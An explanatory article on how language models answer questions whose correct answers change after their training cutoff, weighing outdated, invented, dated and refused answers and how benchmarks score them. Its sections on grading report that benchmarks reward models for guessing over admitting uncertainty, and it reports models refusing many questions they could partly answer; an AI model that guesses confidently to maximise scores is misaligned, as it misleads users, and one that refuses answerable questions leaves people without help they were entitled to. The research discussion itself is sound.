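# Falling back to an earlier correct answer when a language model does not know the latest one

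## What a model knows about facts that change

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and anything it can recall without looking it up comes from that text. The date after which the training data contain little or nothing is the model's training cutoff, and people go on using the model for months or years beyond it. This gap matters for time-sensitive questions, whose correct answers change over time, such as who leads a government, who coaches a team, or which country last hosted the World Cup. It doesn't matter for stable facts such as the boiling point of water.

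Suppose A held a post from 2010 to 2017, B from 2018 to 2020, C in 2021 and 2022, and D since 2023. Someone asks a model without web search who holds the post, and the model can reliably recall C but not D. It can give five kinds of response.

| Response | Without a date | With a date |
|---|---|---|
| D, the current holder | true | "D, as of 2023" is true |
| C, the latest holder it knows | false today | "C, as of 2022" is true |
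| B or A, an older holder | false today | "B, as of 2020" is true, but older than it need be |
| E, who never held the post | false | false with any date |
| "I don't know" | makes no claim about the post | |

Readers take a bare answer, one without a date, as a statement about the present. "C" alone is therefore an outdated answer, which was once correct but is now wrong. Adding the date gives a dated answer, "C, as of 2022", which stays true however many successors follow. A dated answer is false if the date is wrong, as in "B, as of 2022". E is an invented answer, and it is false with any date because it was never correct.

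Outdated answers can far outnumber invented ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked two small open OLMo2 models 18 questions about facts that change, each in three wordings, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as current if it held around the models' cutoff at the end of 2023. The base models, trained only on raw text, gave the current answer 4% of the time, a real but older one 81% of the time and an invented one 15% of the time. They never refused to answer. Adding the right date would have made the older answers correct. Versions further trained on instructions refused 54% of the questions and invented answers to 5%, which leaves about 41% for real answers, current or old. These percentages may not carry over to large models.

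### Two ways to miss the latest answer

D may have taken office after the cutoff. If a model's cutoff is the end of 2022, its training data then contains no report of D in the post, and no method of training on that data can teach the model that D holds it.

D may also have taken office before the cutoff, but the training data mention this too seldom for the model to learn it. People keep writing about an event for years in follow-up stories, biographies and encyclopedia articles, and other sites copy what they write. When a developer gathers text at the end of 2023, people have had more than a decade to write about A's time in office and at most a year to write about D's.

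In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) measured the effect on new Korean words. They dated each word by its first known use and asked models to define it. Five recent models could define only 13 to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, with a cutoff in February 2026, defined 69% of the words from 2020 that the researchers had collected on the web, and 42% of those from 2025. Older words also appeared in more documents, with a median of 14 for words at least five years old at the cutoff and 6 for words less than two years old. These counts come from the researchers' own corpus and are only a proxy for the models' training data. New words also differ from new office holders in two ways. A reader can sometimes work out a new compound from its parts but can't work out D's name from the post, and a new head of government gets far more press than a slang word. *Time Awareness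 in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that accuracy on dated events falls as the events get closer to the cutoff.

A new web crawl updates a model's knowledge less than one might expect because it includes a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and checked which month's versions a model predicted best. They call that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. RedPajama, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its effective cutoff was mid-2019. They traced this to the training data, where more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Those versions came in through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the filters for duplicates missed them. Models trained on the Pile,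 an older collection, had effective cutoffs that matched the date of its official Wikipedia copy, which its builders had deliberately counted three times.

Models can learn something from recent text even when they don't retain the facts in it. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the opening "In 2019 there", varied the year, and recorded the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. For the smaller OLMo2 model, that year was 2023, its cutoff year. But as noted above, base models from the same family gave the current answer to questions whose answers change over time in 4% of cases.

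Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found the opposite trend over a longer span in *The Future of Facts*. They asked large commercial models for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and the models tended to do better on later years. Davidson and colleagues link this to the growth of the web. This need not contradict the Korean result, because the web can have more text about 2020 than about 2005 even though people have had little time to write about the last year or so before a model's cutoff. Closing prices and scores also go into databases the same day, so a model's knowledge of them depends less on what people write afterwards.

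Coverage also varies by place. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of questions about notable events around the world, counts the events that Wikipedia's yearly pages list for each country between 2015 and 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had many times the average, and most African countries fell into the two lowest tiers. If the post in the example is a ministry in a small country, D could still be missing from a model whose cutoff came years after the handover.

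### Partial cutoffs

A single cutoff date is therefore a poor description of what a model can recall. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to find the real boundaries by asking models about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 that they judged impossible to answer before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know", and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. They then put the scores in date order and used changepoint detection, a statistical method, to find the dates at which the average dropped sharply, without having to guess in advance how many there were.

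For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it located two drops. The average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Refusals rose from 29% to 47% to 95% over the same periods. Anthropic gives the cutoff as January 2025, which fits the later drop but doesn't explain the earlier one. A boundary like the one in February 2023, after which a model answers some questions and misses many others, is a partial cutoff. D took office in 2023, so the change from C to D could easily fall in the period that the model knows only partly.

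The cause of the earlier drop is less clear. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of later text. Their own results cast some doubt on this. At least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, show a drop in the second half of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine ended their main data collection in the same two weeks. The developers may share a source of web text that has less material from that point on, or the questions may simply get harder. Refusals also make the drop harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events can score zero on an event that its training data cover.

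A model's own account of its cutoff is no more reliable. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a single drop in score, at September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues list the developer's stated cutoff as July 2024, but when they asked the model, it answered September 2021. It also refused only 32% of the questions about events after the drop, and its average score on those questions was 0.19, so a large share of its answers were wrong.

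### Old text against new

A model can also give an outdated answer although its training data taught it the newer one. Pretraining mixes text from many years, much of it undated. A 2014 sentence saying that A "is the head" of an agency was correct then and is still on the web. The model learns from eight years of such sentences about A and perhaps one year about D, and hardly any of them indicate that A has been replaced. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) calls this clash between versions of a fact within a model's training "intra-memory conflict". It can have a large effect on answers. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that Llama 2's answers fitted 2019 best, although its cutoff was September 2022. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that supplying the date of each text during training eases the problem.

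*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines how often old and new answers compete in this way and how often the model simply lacks the new one. The researchers took 8,746 changes of post-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They compared the probabilities that each of four open base models, none above 8 billion parameters, gave to the old and new names. The old name was more probable in 53 to 54% of cases. They then excluded cases where the new name stayed improbable even when the question specified a date in the new holder's term. This removed between a third and nearly three quarters of the cases, depending on the model. Of the remaining cases, 4 to 10% were clear conflicts, in which the model preferred the old name for the plain question and the new name for the dated one.

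Clear conflict between the old and new answers explains only a small part of the outdated answers in these models, and missing knowledge of the new answer seems to explain a good deal more. Some of the changes in the set happened in 2024, after the cutoff of at least one of the models. Conflict was most common for heads of state. In 61 to 81% of the conflict cases, putting a date in front of the question was enough to get the new name. This figure is high partly because a case counted as a conflict only if a dated question favored the new name. Still, some outdated answers can be corrected by asking a better question, without giving the model new knowledge.

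Davidson and colleagues deliberately created competition between old and new answers. They trained models on ten paraphrases of each of several made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Once a model had learned a fact, they trained it on the same sentences with a different answer. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but they tended to confirm both the old answer and the new one when asked whether each was correct. Nothing in the second round of text retracted the old answer. News reports that D has taken office likewise rarely correct every page that names C. The experiment favored the new answer more than pretraining usually does, because the new answer came last, whereas ordinary training data mix the years together.

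### Fallback

Zhao and colleagues say that when a model really does not know the answer for the target year, it should use fallback, which means giving the most recent earlier answer it can recall reliably. The target year is the year the user is asking about, usually the present, and the answer the model goes back to is called the latest supported answer. In the example that is C, and the model might respond, "The latest holder I can confirm is C, in 2022. That may have changed."

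Such a response leaves out only the claim that C holds the post today, because the model has no support for it. The user still learns that C held the post in 2022, which a refusal would have left out, and can use that name and year to look for a successor.

The year in the response must be a year when the answer was true, not the year of the model's cutoff. Suppose a model with a cutoff of December 2023 never learned about D. "As of December 2023, C" is false, though it looks like a careful dated answer, while "C, in 2022" is true whether D is missing because of the cutoff or because of thin coverage. Fallback is also wrong when the model can recall D reliably but an older name comes up first, because D is then the latest supported answer and going back to C discards it.

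## The argument for giving the latest supported answer

Whether "C, in 2022" is a better response than a guess or a refusal depends on how likely each response is to be true, how much a true one helps the reader and how much a false one harms them. A small expected-value calculation combines these factors, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any experiment.

Let a correct answer about the present be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a false statement −c. A true dated answer is worth v, between 0 and 1, because it helps the reader but doesn't settle who holds the post now. Three probabilities complete the picture:

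- p is the chance that a guess at the present is right, where the guess is some name other than C.
- q is the chance that the old answer was right for its date, meaning that C did hold the post in 2022.
- s is the chance that a correct answer still holds after Δ years. If answers to the question change at a rate of ρ a year, s = exp(−ρΔ).

Suppose p = 0.3, q = 0.9, v = 0.4 and c = 1. The post changes hands every four years on average, so ρ = 0.25. The old answer is two years old, so Δ = 2 and s = exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

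| Response | Chance that it is true | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess at the present | p = 0.30 | p − c(1 − p) | −0.40 |
| Refusal | makes no claim | 0 | 0 |
| "C" | qs = 0.55 | qs − c(1 − qs) | 0.09 |
| "C, in 2022" | q = 0.90 | qv − c(1 − q) | 0.26 |

The bare answer is true only if C held the post in 2022 and still holds it, so its chance of being true is q times s. The dated answer is true if C held the post in 2022. It scores less than half as much when it is true, but it is false one time in ten, while the bare answer is false nearly half the time. The guess does worst, and it couldn't do much better with these values of q and s, because C has a 55% chance of still being in the post, which leaves at most 45% for any other name.

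The choice of 0.4 for v is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. The dated answer beats refusal when v is above 0.11, and beats the bare answer when v is above 0.21. The formula for the dated answer contains neither ρ nor Δ, so a model can give that answer without knowing today's date or how often the post changes hands, but it would need both to judge whether "C" alone is safe.

### When a refusal is better

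Refusing is better than giving the dated answer when qv − c(1 − q) is below zero, which happens when c is greater than qv/(1 − q), or 3.6 in the example. If a false answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should decline even though it is 90% sure about 2022. Some evaluators set the penalty that high. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before they answer, gives +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A full answer is then worth giving at 80% confidence. In the example, the dated answer would need 91%, since it earns fewer points when it is right and loses as many when it is wrong.

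No single c suits every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little damage, with a false capacity limit for an elevator. In medicine, law and voting, an old answer can also do harm even when it is true and correctly dated. Suppose a model tells someone that in 2022 voters could register on election day, and the state has since ended this. The statement is accurate, but a reader who relies on it may still miss the chance to vote. Here v is negative, so the dated answer is worth less than a refusal however small c is. A response that leaves out the old rule and names the election office would serve this reader better.

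The age of information doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) gives the example of a doctor searching a melanoma patient's records in March 2025. The records contain a gene mutation found in 2021, a 2023 drug regimen that doctors have since replaced, and a 2023 scan contradicted by the later course of the disease. The mutation is the oldest entry and still guides treatment. The statement "As of 2023, the patient was on this regimen" is true, but a doctor who acted on it could give the wrong drug.

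This objection rules out fallback in some cases, but not in general. Whether it applies also depends on who is asking. A lawyer handling a dispute over a 2022 contract may need the 2022 rule rather than the current one. The target year is then 2022, and the old rule is the correct answer.

### When the date is not worth adding

The bare answer is better than the dated one when s is greater than (v + c)/(1 + c). This threshold does not depend on q, because an error about 2022 makes both answers equally wrong (leaving aside the rare case where C took the post later). In the example the threshold is 0.7, and at a rate of 0.25 changes a year, s stays above it for about 17 months. For the boiling point of water, s is 1, so the date is never worth adding.

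The 17 months shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. At that point the bare answer is false 37% of the time, which few people would accept from a reference work, and it scores better than the dated answer only because c = 1 is such a mild penalty for a false answer. With c = 3, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the period shrinks to about eight months. Holding v fixed also undervalues the dated answer. A reader who knows that a post rarely changes hands can infer from "C, in 2022" that C is probably still there, so v should rise towards 1 as s does.

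The formula for s comes from research on planning. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, wanted a factory robot to predict how long trucks would wait at a loading dock. Most planning programs of the time treated a fact as true until a predicted event made it false. But a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone by the next ride, without knowing who will take it or when. Dean and Kanazawa therefore gave each kind of fact a survivor function, the probability that it still holds after a given time. One of the two forms they used was exponential decay. For example, the probability that a truck is still waiting at the dock might fall by 5% every 15 minutes.

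Exponential decay assumes that the chance of a change in the next month is the same however long the current answer has lasted. Elected offices with fixed terms break this assumption. The chance that a president is still in office stays near 1 until the end of the term and then drops within a day. Dean and Kanazawa expected such jumps. In their example, several drivers leave at once after an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes. A model can estimate the chance that a president is still in office better from the election calendar than from any constant rate.

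Karhade found a more gradual departure from a constant rate of change. Karhade grouped facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records by how they change, then fitted a curve that lets the rate rise or fall with a value's age. In every Wikipedia group and in nine of the ten patient groups (all but chemotherapy drugs), the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. This suggests that assuming a constant rate overestimates how likely long-standing answers are to change. Pooling could explain some of the pattern, though. If a group mixes facts that change quickly with facts that change slowly, the values that last longest mostly belong to the slow ones, so the group's rate falls with age even if each fact's rate is constant.

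### How the rate differs between questions

One can estimate ρ from a fact's history. *HALO* (2025), a method for filtering outdated facts from databases, uses the average time between past updates to calculate a half-life, and from that a decay rate. A rate of 0.25 a year corresponds to a half-life of 2.8 years. The current answer is still in effect, and leaving it out makes answers look shorter-lived than they are, so Karhade counts it as having lasted at least until now. Change rates can also help identify answers that need checking, although Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found a better signal inside the models themselves.

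The rate at which the correct answer changes greatly affects the bare answer. The table varies only this rate and keeps q = 0.9, c = 1 and a gap of two years.

| Average time between changes | ρ per year | s after two years | Value of the bare old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 | almost 0 | −1.00 |
| One year | 1 | 0.14 | −0.76 |
| Four years | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Twenty years | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
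| Never changes | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, built a dataset called RecencyQA to test whether models can tell such questions apart. It sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". It also marks whether that interval is stable. The interval is stable for 2,910 questions, such as one about the date of an annual summit, and depends on circumstances for the other 1,121. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and then not at all until the next ones, so no single ρ fits a question about who leads it.

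The labels are estimates. Piryani and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to classify each question 13 times and took the most common class. They used a vote among three commercial models to decide whether the interval was stable, and checked the result against the spread of Llama's labels. When six graduate students labeled a sample of 240 questions, their majority label matched the dataset's for 76% of the intervals and 78% of the stability labels.

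Six open models then had to name the class from the question alone. The best result was 52%, from Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters and a few worked examples in the prompt, and it rose to 79% when a neighboring class also counted as correct. Confusing neighboring classes can still change whether the bare answer is better than a refusal. "Within a year" and "within a few years" are neighbors, and in the table above, moving from one year to four takes the bare answer from clearly worse than a refusal to slightly better. The dated answer stays at 0.26 in both rows, provided that v stays the same. When a model is unsure how fast an answer changes, giving the date can therefore limit the harm from misjudging it.

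Models did even worse when circumstances changed the rate. For questions without a stable interval, Piryani and colleagues wrote two short contexts that called for different classes, such as one set during the Olympics and one set between Games. Gemma chose the right class for 47% of the first contexts and 45% of the second, but got both right for only 15% of the questions. If its two answers were independent, both would be right about 21% of the time, so the model seems to have tended to choose the same class whatever the context.

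The medal table is also an example of when fallback doesn't help. If a user asks during the Games which country is leading, naming the country that led the previous Games is no use to them. Nor is an earlier announcement any use to someone who asks what a central bank announced this morning. In such cases v is close to 0. The dated answer could still be false and has no benefit to offset that risk, so it is worth −0.10 in the example, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

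These questions are about events, whereas "Who holds the post?" is about a state that lasts. A report of an event stays true, since a team that won in 2022 will always have won in 2022, but "the latest match" soon refers to a different match. Some cases fall in between, such as the World Cup. "The last World Cup I have a result for is 2022, when Argentina won" is a useful answer because the tournament takes place every four years, so the reader can work out from the date whether another has been played since.

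### Saying less when the evidence runs out

The philosopher Paul Grice described how people usually resolve the same choice in ordinary conversation. In an example from his *Logic and Conversation* (1975), two people are planning a holiday in France. One would like to visit a friend if it isn't too far out of the way, and asks where the friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this answer is less specific than the question calls for.

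Grice explains the reply by a clash between two rules that people expect each other to follow. Speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, and they should not say anything for which they lack adequate evidence. Naming a town would satisfy the first rule but break the second, so the speaker gives a less informative answer. The listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town. Grice also notes that people judge long-windedness less harshly than deliberate falsehood, which supports treating a few extra words about dates as a minor fault.

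"C, in 2022" settles the clash in the same way. Naming D on weak evidence would break the rule about evidence, and a flat "I don't know" would withhold something the model can support. The parallel is imperfect because "the South of France" is a true but vague answer about where the friend lives now, and it narrows the search, whereas C's name may not be part of the present answer and is useful only as a lead. The closest equivalent for the post would be a less precise statement about the present, such as D's party.

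Readers can also miss the implication that the model doesn't know whether the answer is still current. Grice's listener assumes that the speaker would have named the town if possible. Someone who believes that a chatbot is always up to date has no reason to make a similar assumption, and might take "C, in 2022" to mean that C took office in 2022 and is still there. Adding "I don't know whether this has changed" makes the implication explicit. Dating a stable fact causes the opposite misunderstanding, since "As of 2022, Canberra is the capital of Australia" will make some readers wonder whether the capital has changed.

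A reader who ignores even a clear date, or copies out the name alone, is left with the bare answer. This can be an argument for refusing, but not for leaving the date out, since that would give every reader the bare answer. In the original example the bare answer is worth 0.09, so even a reader who drops the date does slightly better than with a refusal. For a post that changes hands every year, the bare answer is worth −0.76, and the average over all readers falls below zero once about a quarter of them drop the date. If the post changes hands every four years but the penalty for an error is three times as large, the average falls below zero once 7% of readers drop it. How many readers do this is an empirical question. Putting the year right beside the name probably helps, because it is harder to lose there than in a disclaimer at the end.

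### Grading that rewards guessing

The guess came last in the example because false answers were penalized, but most tests of language models don't penalize them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". They argue that a refusal earns 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by never refusing, however little it knows. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so the incentive to guess carries over into their products.

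In the worked example, this grading sets c to 0. The guess rises from −0.40 to 0.30 and the bare old answer from 0.09 to 0.55, while refusal stays at 0. The dated answer gets no credit when the key names D, and when C still holds the post, a strict grader may treat "C, in 2022" as a failure to answer. Adding the date can only lose points, so this grading encourages a model to omit it even when it names C.

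OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but if a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect answer −1 and declining 0, it averages −0.51 per question and the newer model averages −0.04.

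Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false answers to pretraining rather than grading. They argue that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the share a base model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in its training data. Little text covers a recent change, for the reasons given earlier, so this argument applies to facts like D's appointment. Grading explains why later training doesn't remove the habit of giving false answers. A model that can search still has an incentive to guess, because the same scores reward a guess whenever the search is inconclusive.

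They propose stating the penalty for an error in each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. They want a model to give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". At t = 0.75, that response is the fallback, "C, in 2022", which has a 90% chance of being true. The guess has a 30% chance and the old answer without a date has 55%, so both fall below the threshold.

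*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested the effect of grading on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and kept the answer only if the two versions agreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers put the scoring rule in the question, the same method improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero.

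Stating a penalty doesn't show a model how reliable its memory is, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out about a similar rule. Even with penalties of 3 and 9 written into the questions, all four models had average scores below zero when they answered without the consistency check, so they would have done better to refuse every question. The case for fallback likewise depends on the model estimating q accurately. If the model believes that q is 0.9 and it is really 0.7, the dated answer is worth −0.02, which is worse than refusing.

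Stating the penalty also leaves the dated answer without its own score. The proposed scoring has three outcomes, correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge are incomplete. OpenAI calls for partial credit when a model expresses uncertainty appropriately, but "C, in 2022" can be a confident statement about 2022. A grader limited to the three outcomes has to count it as correct, although it doesn't name D, incorrect, although it is true, or "I don't know", although it gives the reader a name and a year.

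## How to score an older correct answer

Most factual benchmarks report static accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match one fixed answer key. If the key lists D, the current holder of a post, then the answer "C", an earlier holder, scores 0, and so does "E", who never held it. A developer would want to tell these apart, because only "C" shows that the model has learned something about the post. Answer keys also go out of date. A key written in 2022 would list C, so a model that correctly answers "D" today would score 0, while one that answers "C" would get full marks.

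Scoring every wrong answer as zero hides large differences between models. In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models about 130 facts concerning large countries, famous athletes and major organizations. They took the past and present answers to each question from Wikidata and sorted the models' answers into "correct", "outdated" and "irrelevant" (not among the Wikidata answers). Bloom and OLMo, two open models of about 7 billion parameters, both gave the current answer for 35% of the facts, so they would tie on static accuracy. But Bloom gave an outdated answer for 49% of the facts and an irrelevant one for 16%, while OLMo's figures were 36% and 29%. All these figures slightly overstate the models' performance, since Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted the best of the three answers.

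Their three classes still can't show whether a model falls back to the latest answer it knows. "Outdated" covers both C and A, although A left the post years before C took it. A refusal would count as irrelevant, along with E, because it matches no name on the list.

### Answer keys that go out of date

Mousavi and colleagues avoided using an outdated answer key by fetching the answers from Wikidata at the time of the test. Most benchmarks keep their original key. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. The key for one of them, SelfAware, still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

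A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, which made up 2% of TriviaQA, 20% of TruthfulQA and 10 to 14% of the other three. In July 2025 the researchers looked up the current answers with an automated web search. They also put the questions to eight models, and then compared the key, the web answer and each model's answer using three measures:

- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of time-sensitive questions for which the key differs from the web answer. It was 24% for Natural Questions, 28% for SelfAware, 37% for both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% for BoolQ.
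- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which a model agrees with the web answer but not with the key, so that the benchmark marks a current answer wrong. It ranged from 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ to 24.1% for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is a model's accuracy against the web answers minus its accuracy against the key. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions it was 37.0 − 23.9, or about 13 percentage points. The gap was positive for 70% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark.

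The 64% drift score for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is inconsistent with the other figures. GPT-4o mini agreed with the web answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and on 17.1% it agreed with the web but not with the answer key. It therefore agreed with both on 60.7%, so the key and the web must agree with each other on at least that share. But a drift score of 64% means they agree on at most 36%. Either the model that compared the answers was inconsistent or the published figure is wrong. The range for the other four benchmarks, 24 to 37%, is more reliable, though some of that is probably search error, since reviewers who checked 105 of the web answers found 89.5% of them accurate.

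An old answer key has only a small effect on the overall score of these benchmarks, because most of their questions are about stable facts. Multiplying GPT-4o mini's misleading rate by the share of time-sensitive questions gives a loss of about 0.4 percentage points on TriviaQA, 2.5 on Natural Questions and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. The effect would be much larger on a test with only time-sensitive questions. Based on the worst of these results, an old key would mark nearly a quarter of the model's answers wrong because they are current.

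BoolQ also comes with a Wikipedia passage for each question. When Jiang and colleagues included the passages, GPT-4o mini's gap on BoolQ fell from 4.4 points to −14.9, so its answers matched the old key more often than they matched the current facts. This is not clearly a mistake, because someone given a question with a passage will usually assume that the passage contains the answer.

### Three scores for the same answer

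Zhao and colleagues wanted to give some credit to a model that names an earlier correct answer when it doesn't know the latest one. They tested models on TAQA, a set of questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and scored the results in three ways, all based on F1. F1 is a common measure for short answers that compares the model's words with those of the correct answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "Luis Enrique" and the model writes "Enrique", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

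Let F1(i) be the overlap with the answer that was correct in year i, and let j be the target year. The scores are then:

- Target-year F1 = F1(j).
- Maximum F1 = the highest F1(i) for any year i from 2000 to 2023.
- Decayed F1 = the highest value of F1(i) × α^|i−j| for any year i from 2000 to 2023, with α = 0.8.

The exponent |i−j| is the number of years between year i and the target year. Each year of distance multiplies the credit by 0.8, so an answer three years out of date keeps about half its credit. With α = 1 the decayed score would equal the maximum F1, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the target-year F1.

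The table shows the scores for the running example with a target year of 2022, when C held the post. We assume that the names have no words in common.

| Response | Nearest year in which it was correct | Target-year F1 | Maximum F1 | Decayed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2022 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| A | 2017 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| E | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
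| "I don't know" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B left the post in 2020, two years before the target year, so answering B scores 0.8² = 0.64. A left in 2017, five years before it, so answering A scores 0.8⁵ = 0.33. If the target year is 2023 instead, D gets full marks on all three scores and C gets 0, 1 and 0.8.

Comparing target-year F1 with maximum F1 reveals differences that static accuracy misses. Before any of the researchers' own training, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT had nearly the same target-year F1 for 2022, at 17.2 and 17.1 out of 100. But Llama 2's maximum F1 was 55.9 and ChatGPT's was 46.0, so Llama 2 more often gave an answer that had been correct at some time. The scores don't show whether ChatGPT invented more answers or refused more questions, because both score zero.

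### What these scores miss

Giving a refusal the same score as an invented answer brings back the incentive to guess. Scoring by maximum F1 strengthens that incentive, because a TAQA question has about 16 different answers on average and matching any of them earns full marks.

Stating a date doesn't raise the score either, and it can lower it. If C's name is Jane Smith, the bare answer "Jane Smith" has an F1 of 1 for 2022. In "Jane Smith, in 2022", only two of the four words match, which lowers F1 to 0.67. The full fallback response, "The latest holder I can confirm is Jane Smith, in 2022. That may have changed", scores 0.25 if the grader ignores the word "the", as graders usually do. A grader can avoid this penalty by extracting the name first, but then "B, as of 2022", which is false, scores the same as "B, as of 2020", which is true. B's 0.64 in the table is for a bare answer, which a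 reader in 2022 would take as a false statement about the present. The decayed score is therefore more useful for studying what a model remembers than for judging whether its responses are good.

The same α also applies to every fact. An α of 0.8 corresponds to a rate ρ (from the previous section) of about 0.22 changes a year, or one change every four and a half years. That is reasonable for many political offices. TAQA's answers change faster, about once every 1.4 years on average, and many of its questions are about annual awards and competitions. Naming last year's winner of an annual prize scores 0.8, the same as naming last year's prime minister, although the prime minister is much more likely to still be the correct answer.

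Years are also a crude measure of how far behind a model is. If one person has run a company since 2013, naming the immediate predecessor for the target year 2022 scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, even though the model has missed only one change. D scores 0.80 in the table, more than B, because |i−j| penalizes answers that are too new and too old equally. But D is no better than B for a lawyer who asks who held the post in 2022. Counting only years up to the target year would remove D's credit.

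No score accounts for what the model knows, and this is the omission that matters most for fallback. Suppose one model never learned about C, so B is its latest supported answer, while another knows C well but answers B anyway. Both score 0.64 for 2022, although only the first has done what Zhao and colleagues want. They acknowledge that they can't determine whether a model has seen a particular fact, because the developers haven't disclosed the training data.

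F1 can give credit for wrong answers because it counts partial word overlap, a problem that Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) point out on TAQA in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*. One TAQA question asks which edition of the Producers Guild of America Awards was last held, and in most years the answer differs from the previous one only in its number. If the correct answer is "34th Producers Guild Awards", then "33rd Producers Guild Awards" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75. So does "90th Producers Guild Awards", which hasn't taken place. An invented answer can therefore score well above the 0 it gets in the table.

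They also report that when the correct answer is a year, almost any year of this century scores about 0.5. This suggests that their scorer splits years into pieces, so that "2019" and "2022" share "20". A scorer that compares whole words would give a wrong year 0. To limit such false credit, they kept only the questions on which the smallest Llama 2 model scored above 0.5. This cut TAQA's 9,000 test questions to 2,930, and they used the first 1,000 of these for much of their work. But the filter uses the same F1 score, so it still keeps a question if the model gives the wrong edition number and scores 0.75.

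Exact match gives full credit for the expected answer and none for anything else. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. One part of the benchmark asks who will hold a post on a date in 2050 and accepts only "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2% of the time. "Unknown" is a sensible answer, but "I can't know that, and the latest holder I can confirm is D, in 2024" would score 0 even though it is just as honest and more informative. The score also doesn't show whether Llama 3 8B's other answers named the present holder, an earlier one or somebody it made up.

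### Rules for dated answers

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers they committed to updating, and graded each response in two modes. Relaxed mode requires only the main answer to be correct, while Strict mode requires every claim in the response to be true and up to date. A response that warns it may be out of date, for instance with "as of my knowledge cutoff", passes Strict mode only if the fact has evidently not changed.

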